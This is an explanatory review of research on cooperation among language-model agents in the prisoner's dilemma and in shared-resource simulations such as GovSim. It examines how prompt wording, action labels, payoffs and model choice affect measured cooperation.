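# How Cooperation among Language-Model Agents Depends on Framing, Prompts and Model Choice

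## The games, the agents and the question

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Overfishing and price wars between shops are examples. Economists and psychologists have long studied how people behave in such situations, usually through small games played for points or money. Researchers now have large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. Companies deploy these models as agents that negotiate and decide for their users, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for people in simulated societies. In both uses, it matters whether the models cooperate and whether a small change in the wording of their instructions would alter that.

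In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the best known of these games. The copies cooperated in 98.2% of their decisions when a short paragraph told them what kind of player to be, and in 23.0% when a bulleted list gave them matching instructions. The rules and the points stayed the same. This drop of 75 percentage points suggests that the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent takes the cooperative action, depends at least partly on the prompt. Experimenters therefore have to find out how much of it is due to the prompt and how much to the model.

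### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. To defect is to choose the action that serves oneself at the group's expense. The usual points are these, with your own first in each cell:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

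If the other player cooperates, defecting earns you 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more either way, which makes it the dominant action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, and it gives each player 1 point, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

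That analysis covers a one-shot game, which the players play once. In a repeated game, they play many rounds and remember the earlier ones, so a player can answer defection with defection. A player using tit-for-tat, for instance, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Whether repetition makes cooperation worthwhile depends on how the game ends. If both players know that round ten is the last, no later punishment can deter defection in that round, so both should defect. Their choices in round nine then can't affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

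An uncertain ending can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that another round follows each one with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Continuing to cooperate earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting now earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. Ye and colleagues told their models that the game would last ten rounds, so players who cared only about their own points and expected the same of each other would have defected throughout.

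The public-goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n players receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides it equally among all the players. Each contributed coin returns r coins to the group but only r/n of a coin to the player who gave it. With four players, 10 coins each and a pot that doubles, each player ends with 20 coins if all contribute everything and 10 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 25 coins and the others with 15 each.

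A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. It extends the public-goods problem over time, because what people take now affects how much is available later. For example, suppose a lake holds at most 60 tonnes of fish, and whatever the boats leave doubles by the next season. Starting with a full lake, three boats can take 10 tonnes each every season, because the remaining 30 tonnes grow back to 60. If each takes 15, the remaining 15 tonnes grow to only 30, and the boats empty the lake in the second season if they keep fishing at that rate. A boat that takes more keeps all of its extra catch, but all three share the later loss.

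### How a language model becomes a player

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. It has no memory of its own between requests, so somebody has to write a program around it that builds the prompts, processes the answers and tracks the state of the game. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness and uses "agent" to mean the model and the harness together.

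Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, used a fairly typical set-up. Their prompt opens with a standing instruction that the model is a rational agent playing for real payoffs and should maximise its own total. Next come the rules, with the payoffs shown from the player's point of view, and a history with one line for each past round. The prompt ends with a question to be answered in exactly one word, Cooperate or Defect. The software running the game sends each player such a prompt, reads the two replies as moves, adds them to both histories, and repeats this for fifty rounds. In self-play, where every player is a copy of the same model, the copies interact only through these histories.

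Many experimenters also add a persona, the part of the prompt that tells the model who it is and what goal to pursue. In the GPT-5.2 games, both versions of the persona described a strategic participant who should maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in the opponent. These instructions make the near-total cooperation under one version even more surprising.

Game theory doesn't specify most of the details an experimenter must settle to run such a game. These include the model and its sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At temperature zero, the model always produces the most likely next word. Ye and colleagues used 0.3, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mostly used 0.7. The temperature can decide the result. In one randomly generated dilemma, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B cooperated 98%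 of the time at temperature zero and 1% of the time at 0.7. Because chance plays a part, experimenters repeat each game. It makes sense to count games rather than rounds, because the rounds within a game depend on each other. The GPT-5.2 figures are based on 30 games per persona, or 600 decisions.

The prompt also needs action labels, the words it uses for the options. Cooperate and Defect are common, but in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told their models a story about a criminal interrogation and offered Option A and Option B, with A as the defecting choice. They set the goal as the smallest total penalty, whereas others ask for the most points. The harness can also present the memory of past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without running totals.

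Another design choice is whether the model reasons before it answers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran each game with a one-word answer, with step-by-step reasoning, and with reasoning that the prompt described as hidden from the opponent. This choice probably affects cooperation, as *Exploit or conform?* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models cooperate less than others and that making a model reason more reduces its cooperation.

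Some replies contain no recognisable move. Ye and colleagues ask once more and record a defection if the second reply has none either. Han and colleagues allow two further attempts before doing the same, and require that such cases make up no more than 2% of any collection run. Counting unreadable replies as defections can only lower the measured cooperation rate. A prompt that produced more of them would appear to produce more selfish replies, so it helps to know their share when comparing prompts.

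### Changes that keep the game and changes that do not

To separate the model's behaviour from the prompt's influence, experimenters change the wording and hold the game still. A payoff-preserving change is a change to the prompt that leaves players, actions, information and payoffs the same. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give a formal version for two players. A new presentation f counts as equivalent if each player's old actions match the new ones one to one, through relabelling maps ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and if for every pair of actions

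u′ᵢ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff in the original game and u′ᵢ the payoff under f. Calling the options Circle and Square satisfies this, and so does setting the same numbers in a story about two friends.

Their definition requires the numbers themselves to stay put. Game theory allows slightly more, because the units in which one counts points carry no meaning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced every payoff x in the table with 2x + 1:

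| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 7, 7 | 1, 11 |
| You defect | 11, 1 | 3, 3 |

Defection is still dominant, since 11 beats 7 and 3 beats 1. The new payoffs also should not change the choice of a player who is unsure what the other will do. If the other cooperates with probability p, defecting gains p + 1 points over cooperating in the original table and 2p + 2 in the new one, so the advantage doubles but is always positive. The threshold for cooperation in a game of uncertain length also stays at a δ of one half.

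Han and colleagues multiplied all payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the game mathematically unchanged. They note that an agent can be expected to behave the same way at every scale only if it cares about nothing except the stated payoffs and is indifferent to how the numbers look. People do not fully meet that standard, and their cooperation in this game changes with the size of the stakes. Keeping the game the same is also difficult in practice. The Chinese and Arabic prompts that Han and colleagues took from an earlier project listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward, so the researchers treated their five languages as five different stimuli.

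Other changes alter the game itself. Adding rounds lets players reward or punish each other for earlier moves. Letting them talk adds new actions, such as promises and threats, and new information. Changing the game can affect cooperation far more than changing the wording. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), variations in wording changed how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cooperated in one-shot games by less than one percentage point on average. Under one of the one-shot prompts, the model cooperated 10% of the time. When the same prompt was placed in a repeated game, the model cooperated in the first round 75% of the time if the chance of another round was one in ten, and every time if the chance was nine in ten. In the study's bare configuration, however, first-round cooperation stayed at zero whatever the chance of another round.

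In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for simulations in general, between changes to the set-up and changes to the text that presents a fixed set-up to the model. They count switching models as a change to the set-up. That is reasonable, since a different model is a different player, and game theory doesn't require two players to behave alike.

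### Disposition or surface cue

A disposition is a lasting tendency that predicts what an agent does across situations that share the relevant features. Psychologists have evidence for such tendencies in people. One of their measures, social value orientation, uses how a person divides resources between themselves and somebody else to estimate how much weight they give to the other's welfare. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that this score correlates with cooperation in the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to end the game with the larger share of a pot or to let the pot grow. Behaviour in one task therefore helps predict behaviour in the other, even though the tasks look quite different.

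A surface cue is a feature of the prompt that changes behaviour without changing anything relevant to the decision. If a cue causes cooperation, agents should stop cooperating when an experimenter removes it, and they may cooperate in games where doing so makes no sense if the cue is added. Cooperation that comes from a disposition should persist under new labels and a new layout, and should respond when the incentives change.

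That last condition matters as much as the others because, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out, a model can give the same answers under every wording by ignoring the game entirely. A program that always printed "Cooperate" would pass any test of rewording without considering the payoffs. Experimenters therefore need to vary the wording while keeping the payoffs fixed, and also vary the payoffs while keeping the wording fixed. If a model's answers change with the cover story, that is not necessarily a fault, because the story can tell a player something about who the opponent is likely to be.

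There are four main views of what drives the behaviour. The first is that cooperation depends on the wording of the prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the words Cooperate and Defect themselves triggered it in the models they examined. The second is that each model acquires its own stable way of playing in training and carries it from game to game, although Han and colleagues warn against reading cooperation rates as fixed traits. The third is that models take too much or give too little because they predict the consequences of their choices poorly. The fourth is that behaviour depends on the rules of the game, so the same model cooperates where players can talk, punish or meet again and defects where they cannot.

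These views are partly compatible, but they do not fit the evidence equally well. In the GPT-5.2 games, cooperation fell from 98% to 23% when a bulleted list replaced the paragraph, although the rules and the consequences of each action stayed the same. That drop is hard to explain by rules or foresight alone. The GPT-4.1 result is hard to explain by wording alone, because ordinary rewording had almost no effect while the prospect of further rounds had a large one. Even that result does not fully separate the explanations, since a model learns about further rounds by reading more words.

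## The GovSim experiments on shared fisheries, pastures and rivers

Researchers can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the wording by keeping the rules the same and changing the story around them. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) later used GovSim to study relationships between agents, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) added rules that the agents write and vote on.

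### One month on the lake

All five agents run on the same model and differ only in name: John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, which is also the most it can hold. Each month then follows the same steps:

1. Each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The program removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish ton by ton at random.
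3. A simulated mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything again. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months.

The harness gives each agent a written memory. Before a harvest, the model receives the rules, its notes from earlier months and a request to think step by step. After the discussion, it writes down what to remember for planning, and it also draws general conclusions from its notes. According to the rules, each ton earns a thousand dollars and each fisherman wants the best long-run income. The rules don't specify a last month, so the agents can't reason backwards from a fixed end, as players in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma can.

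Piatti and colleagues tried to write instructions that would push the models towards neither cooperation nor greed. But the rules contain one worked example, in which five fishermen take a total of 30 tons from a stock of 90 and the lake recovers to 100. That is a restrained catch of 6 tons each, so the example may encourage the models to moderate their own catches.

### How much the lake can bear

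The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that doesn't reduce next month's stock. With a stock of h tons and a catch of x, the lake holds 2(h − x) tons next month, up to the limit of 100. The stock doesn't shrink as long as x is at most h/2. The threshold for a full lake is therefore 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The table shows the stock at the start of each month if every agent keeps asking for the same amount.

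| Catch per agent | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| 12 tons | 100 | 80 | 40 | empty |
| 20 tons | 100 | empty | empty | empty |

If each agent takes 11 tons a month, together they ask for 55 tons in month four, when only 30 are left, and they empty the lake. At 10 tons each, the fish would have lasted the year. The survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months, can therefore exaggerate small differences in behaviour.

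The incentive to overfish resembles the one in the public-goods game. Suppose five fishers each catch 10 tons and one of them, Luke, takes an eleventh. That ton would have become two by next month, so the group must then catch two tons less to restore the lake. If all five share the cut equally, Luke gains 1 ton and loses 0.4. A player who keeps one unit out of the pot in a five-player public-goods game, where the pot doubles, also gains 1 and loses 0.4.

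Destroying the lake, however, is a poor strategy even for a selfish player. If the other four keep to 10 tons, Luke can take the remaining 60 in the first month, but a steady 10 tons a month would bring him 120 over the year. Grabbing fish early makes sense mainly for a player who expects the others to do the same. A collapse in the first month can therefore come from distrust or bad planning as well as from greed, and the survival rate doesn't show which.

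### Results from 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, with five runs per model and story. These were the leading models of spring 2024, and the results are now history. Only five of the models ever kept a resource alive for twelve months:

| Survival rate | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
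| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

In every scenario, most of the smaller models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Haiku) exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. Piatti and colleagues concluded that all but the most powerful models fail, but Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, later found that a newer model with 14 billion parameters could sustain the resource.

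The samples are very small. GPT-4o's 53.3% survival rate is 8 runs out of 15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 75%. Claude 3 Opus survived in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6, so the ranking of these three could easily be luck. Results for a single story are even less certain because each story had only five runs. A model that survives in all five might have a true survival rate as low as 57%, and one that fails in all five might have a rate as high as 43%. These intervals also assume independent runs, but the experiments used a temperature of zero, so five runs of one prompt may be nearly identical. They are better evidence about that exact prompt than about fishing stories in general.

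Some differences between stories are still too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4-turbo survived in all five fishery runs and none of the five pasture runs. If the story made no difference and the runs were independent, all five survivals would occur in the same story less than 1% of the time.

The totals also show roughly what went wrong. In the fishery, GPT-4-turbo's agents caught about 9 tons each per month. In the pasture, every run ended after two months, by which time the five agents together had used about 116 hectares of grass. If they used X hectares in the first month, 2(100 − X) were available in the second, and fewer than 5 remained when the pasture collapsed. X must therefore have been between 80 and 84 on average, or 16 to 17 hectares per agent, which is too far above the sustainable share of 10 to be a rounding error. The agents used this much before their first discussion,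 when they had only the prompt to go on.

GPT-4o kept the fish population from collapsing in every run, but it left much of the sustainable catch unused. Each agent caught an average of 71 tons over the year, when 120 were possible. In one recorded discussion, the agents had just caught 49 tons in total, which a full lake can sustain. One agent expressed concern that this was close to the limit, and another proposed a limit of 40 tons.

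### Are the three stories the same game?

Piatti and colleagues describe the resource dynamics of the three stories as mathematically equivalent:

| | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent chooses | tons of fish to catch | flocks of sheep to graze | pallets of widgets to make |
| The group shares | tons of fish | hectares of grass | unpolluted water, in percent |
| One unit uses up | 1 ton | 1 hectare | 1% of the water |

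A catch of 10 tons in the fishery corresponds to 10 flocks in the pasture or 10 pallets in the river scenario, and each ton or flock earns a thousand dollars. Switching from the fishery to the pasture is therefore close to what Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define as a payoff-preserving change.

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the model may do better in the fishery because it has to track only one quantity there, while in the other stories it has to connect two, such as sheep and grass. This is plausible for GPT-4-turbo, but it doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus, which survived in more pastures (four) than lakes (three). Converting sheep to grass is also simple, since one flock always eats one hectare.

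The fishery and pasture prompts differ in other ways that could matter. A fisherman earns money by selling fish, while a shepherd saves money by not having to buy food for flocks that graze. A model may infer that flocks left at home need bought food, which makes holding back look more expensive. The pasture prompt also switches between sheep and flocks of sheep. Its question omits the words "this month", which the fishery prompt includes, and the omission might make the choice look less like one in a series.

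The pollution scenario is the least natural of the three, because a real factory can usually keep making widgets beside a filthy river, whereas fishing ends when the lake is empty. A model that relies on what it has read about factories might therefore underestimate the danger, even if the rules state it. Claude 3 Opus exhausted the river in the first month of all five runs.

Because these details all change together, the results can't show which ones matter. Testing that would require intermediate versions, such as a pasture whose shepherds are paid for each flock, or a lake where the agents choose how many boats to send out and each boat catches one ton.

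### Runs without discussion

To find out how much the group chat contributes, Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models with the highest survival rates. The table gives the average number of months survived, with discussion before the slash and without it after.

| | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 / 12.0 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 9.2 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 / 12.0 | 2.0 / 2.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
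| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 / 10.5 | 10.2 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 3.0 |

Without discussion, the share of harvests above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points. Piatti and colleagues therefore call communication critical for cooperation. The evidence that discussion helps groups survive is much weaker. Groups without it lasted about one month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.109), and in the fishery no model did worse on survival. When GPT-4o's agents could not talk, they overfished in about a third of their harvests in the fishery, up from almost none, but the fish stock still lasted the year.

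Discussion most clearly helped GPT-4o in the river and Claude 3 Opus in the pasture. Claude 3 Opus's result in the river shows the risk of reading too much into single cells. When discussion was available, its agents ruined the river in the first month, before any of them had spoken, yet the river lasted almost four months when discussion was unavailable. Discussion can't have caused that difference, so it must be due to chance or some change in the prompt.

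The agents harvest before they talk, which restricts how much discussion can help weaker models. A group that takes everything in the first month never gets the chance to agree on a limit. Groups that did talk mostly negotiated limits or shared information. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the messages by type, and it classed only about 1% as excuses or punishment. One of the researchers agreed with its more detailed labels 72% of the time, so the shares are approximate.

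### A greedy newcomer

In another test, four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer's persona was someone who wanted only to make money, was willing to break rules and did not care whether any fish remained. Piatti and colleagues report that the survival rate across all three stories fell from 53.3% (8 of 15 runs) to 33.3% (5 of 15). With so few runs, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

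All five surviving groups were fisheries. In one of them, the newcomer took a large catch in month four, then caught less after the others talked to it about their limits. The agents' average catch over the year was 81 tons, compared with 71 in GPT-4o's ordinary fishery runs. So the newcomer did not necessarily make the group poorer, probably because the original agents had been leaving so many fish in the lake, but it did make the catches less equal.

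No pasture or river survived the year in runs with a greedy newcomer. But the newcomer arrived only in month four, and the rivers lasted 3.4 months on average, so at least one river must have collapsed before then. The test also gave the other four agents a new persona that described them as locals who cared about the village and its people. The ordinary runs did not describe them this way, so the comparison mixes the effect of the greedy agent with the effect of the other agents' kinder persona.

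### The 2025 reproduction

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model and found the same pattern of successes and failures. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived in every run, as did DeepSeek-V3, a newer open-weight model. GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models collapsed within two months. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely replicated the original results on model size.

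GPT-4o's agents again fished too cautiously, catching 71.3 tons each over the year, almost exactly what they had caught in the original study. This looks like a stable tendency, but the prompt was the same both times, so it might equally be a stable response to that particular prompt.

In every run with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the five agents each took 20 tons and emptied the lake in the first month, leaving no fish to reproduce. In a later run with other models, a GPT-4o-mini agent defended its 20 tons as a balance between a large catch and leaving enough for the future. If that explanation is accurate, the agent misjudged the sustainable catch by a factor of two.

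#### Japanese prompts

Curvo and colleagues also translated the fishery scenario into Japanese. They expected text from a culture associated with collectivism might make the models more cooperative. DeepSeek-V3 again survived twelve months and GPT-4o-mini one. GPT-4o reached eleven months according to the results table and twelve according to a figure caption.

Curvo and colleagues concluded that the language made no significant difference. That is a fair conclusion about survival, but the catches did change. DeepSeek-V3's agents caught 119 tons each over the year in English and 86 in Japanese, while GPT-4o's caught 71 and 87. The researchers give no spread for the Japanese figures, so it's hard to tell how much of this is noise. The test was also unlikely to find the expected effect, because two of the three models already survived the full year in English and could not improve on that.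 The translation came from an online service, and no native speaker checked it.

#### Mixed groups

The next question was whether a good manager could rescue a bad one. Curvo and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini agents in groups with stronger models, with three runs for each combination:

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 months |
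| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 months |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 month |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 months |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 months |

In one of the surviving groups, the four DeepSeek-V3 agents caught 10 tons each in the first month and the GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20. The others asked it about this, and all five agreed on a limit of 10 tons each. One agent argued that this would leave 50 tons, which would grow back to 100. That would be true of a full lake, but the group had just taken 60 tons, so the lake would hold only 80 the next month and the sustainable limit would be 8 tons each.

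If the agents keep catching 10 tons each after such a start, the lake goes from 80 tons to 60 to 20, and they empty it in month four. This may be what happened to the GPT-4-turbo groups, which lasted 3.7 months on average. GPT-4-turbo had a perfect record in fisheries it had to itself, where 10 tons per agent was the right catch every month. In the DeepSeek-V3 group, one agent cut its catch to 6 tons in the second month. The group must have made further cuts later, because that month's total of 46 tons was still too high.

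Curvo and colleagues read these runs as evidence that strong models can influence weak ones through communication. The GPT-4o-mini agents reduced their catches after the first discussion. But groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents had never reached a second month, so nobody knows what they would have done after a discussion with each other. Starting such a group with a lake large enough to survive the first harvest would show this.

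### The trash version

The reproduction's most striking result comes from a new scenario about a shared house. Trash builds up, and each month the five housemates decide how much to take out, which requires time and resources. The house becomes unlivable if the trash reaches 100 units. Most of the models that had failed in the fishery succeeded here. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B, both Llama-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B kept the house livable for twelve months in every run. Of the smaller models, only Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B never did, and Llama-2-7B did in one of three runs.

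The two versions are not mathematically equivalent, although Curvo and colleagues say they are. They connect the difference in results with loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Several models went from complete failure to complete success, which would be one of the largest framing effects in the literature if the versions were equivalent.

If the group removes 40 units from a stock of 80 and the remainder doubles, as in the fishery, the stock returns to 80 in both versions. So 40 tons is the most the group can safely take from the lake, and 40 units is the least it can safely remove from the house. An agent that takes too much destroys the lake but only makes the house cleaner. GPT-4o-mini agents usually take 20 units each, which would empty a full lake in one month or clear 100 units of trash from the house. A model that ignored the story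 and always answered 20 would therefore fail the lake version and pass the house version.

The trash version changes the game as well as the story, because no relabelling of the actions gives it the same payoffs as the fishing version. Catching an extra ton of fish could instead be matched with leaving a unit of trash for the others, since both help the individual and harm the group. But a single fisherman can empty the whole lake however restrained the other four are, whereas four housemates can still take out all the trash even if the fifth removes none.

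The survival figures therefore can't show that the models were averse to losses, or even that they behaved more cooperatively. A better test of loss aversion would keep the lake and its rules but describe a small catch as a loss relative to the income the fisherman expected.

The story did affect what the agents proposed to each other. In the house, they often suggested taking turns at the extra work. Curvo and colleagues never saw this in the fishery, and they attribute it to the way people share household chores. In one case, five DeepSeek-V3 agents had all fallen short of their agreed minimum of 15 units each. In the discussion that followed, they lowered the minimum to 12 and added a rota under which one volunteer a month would take out 5 more.

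## The view that cooperation follows the words in the prompt

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the text of one prisoner's dilemma piece by piece. Three of the four models they tested almost always cooperated until the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were removed. They conclude that these words trigger the cooperation. If they are right, a high cooperation rate under those labels is poor evidence of how a model would behave in a fishery or a negotiation where nobody uses those words.

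### Five versions of one game

The four models are Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B from Meta, and Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their internal calculations. In each game, a model plays fifty rounds against itself and gives one-word answers.

The first prompt names the game and even gives away the theory: it states that the Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would do better by cooperating. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then made four changes, keeping each one as they added the next:

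1. They removed the sentence about the equilibrium.
2. They replaced the game's name with a neutral description of a task for two players.
3. They replaced every payoff x with 2x + 1.
4. They replaced Cooperate with Circle and Defect with Square.

The table gives the first player's average cooperation rate at a temperature of 0.7.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
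| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No equilibrium sentence | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated despite instructions to maximise their own total and a first prompt that described defection as the equilibrium. Removing the theory, the name and the original numbers hardly changed how often they cooperated. Replacing two words then lowered their cooperation rates by 42 to 64 percentage points. Each later version had only three to five runs at this temperature, but the drop is too large and consistent across the three models to dismiss as noise.

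Under neutral labels, cooperation rates are closer to 50% than to zero. If the familiar labels had been all that kept the models from defecting, removing them should have produced rates near zero. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-72B chose Circle, the cooperative option, in every round, and Llama-3-70B chose it in 74% of rounds. Only Qwen2.5-32B mostly defected, cooperating in 8% of rounds. So the familiar labels may do less to create cooperation than to keep it stable when the models' choices are partly random.

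Llama-3-8B doesn't fit the claim about labels. Its cooperation rate rose from 2% to 100% while the options were still called Cooperate and Defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos infer that this model defects because it recognises the named game rather than because it works through the payoffs. That would still be an effect of wording, but it would come from the game's name rather than the option labels, and it would run in the opposite direction. Part of the rise came when only the payoffs changed, but the 51% average at that step varied so much between runs that the increase could be chance. Han and colleagues found that rescaling the payoffs affected other models. With payoffs below one unit, some models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

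The labels also lost most of their effect when the models reasoned before answering. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report these games by their Nash distance, which measures how far the players' choices are from an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, it equals the sum of the two players' cooperation rates, so half of it is their average rate. With step-by-step reasoning on the named game, the distance was 0.00 for Llama-3-70B, 0.29 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.44 for Qwen2.5-32B. Their cooperation rates therefore fell from 100% to 0%, about 15% and 22%, with the same labels. When the prompt described the reasoning as hidden from the opponent, the three rates were between 42% and 67% and varied widely from run to run.

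### Six unfamiliar dilemmas

The standard prisoner's dilemma may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and the labels Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas. They report cooperation rates of 0% to 39% for the three larger models in these six. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one dilemma, 31% in another and almost never in the other four.

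The published rates probably don't count every decision. In one game, Llama-3-8B has a cooperation rate of 0% and a Nash distance of 0.98. Both can be true only if the rate covers one player, or only those rounds in which both players cooperated. Halving the Nash distance gives the share of all decisions that were cooperative:

| | Published rate | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0–95% | 10–96% |
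| Llama-3-70B | 7–39% | 24–56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4–11% | 21–35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0–1% | 4–23% |

The corrected shares are higher, but they are still far below the 100% that the larger models reached on the named game.

The change in payoffs could also explain some of this drop. In one of the dilemmas, mutual defection earns the two players 5 and 6 points, and mutual cooperation earns them 6 and 7. Mutual cooperation therefore adds a fifth or less to each player's earnings, whereas in the standard game it triples them. By another measure, this dilemma is no harder than the standard game, because when the number of rounds is uncertain, the threshold for cooperation in both is a one-half chance of another round. Four of the six dilemmas, including this one, have that threshold, and the other two have thresholds of 5/8 and 6/7.

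These games changed the payoffs and the labels together, so they can't show which change lowered cooperation. A test of the same six dilemmas with the options called Cooperate and Defect is missing. If the larger models cooperated in nearly every round of that test, the case that the labels lowered cooperation would be much stronger.

The results from the other random games make it hard to believe that the wording was masking an ability to play well. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen2.5-72B's play was close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B's in 17%, Llama-3-8B's in 8% and Llama-3-70B's in none. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a circuit triggered by words suppresses equilibrium play, and that a lack of competence does not explain its absence, but their results fit better with the view that these models had learned how to respond to a familiar game and often had no good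 strategy for an unfamiliar one.

### The same words in other models

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the words more directly by swapping the payoffs for "cooperate" and "defect". In the swapped game, players each serve one year in prison if both defect and three if both cooperate. Cooperating becomes the selfish choice because it shortens a player's own sentence whatever the other does. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo opened with "cooperate" in every run of the named game, both before and after the swap. In some of their written reasoning, the models recommended tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation, without accounting for the swap.

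A player who followed the payoffs consistently, whether for selfish or cooperative reasons, should have changed its answer. Ong's result is good evidence that both models relied on the word, or on a memorised strategy that contains it. But when Ong removed the prison story and called the options X and Y, both models usually opened with the option that was better for the pair, in 75% to 100% of runs with the original payoffs and 70% to 100% with the swapped ones. The models still cooperated without the vocabulary, and they followed the payoffs more closely. Each condition had 20 runs, and Ong measured only the first round, so these figures don't show whether that cooperation would have lasted.

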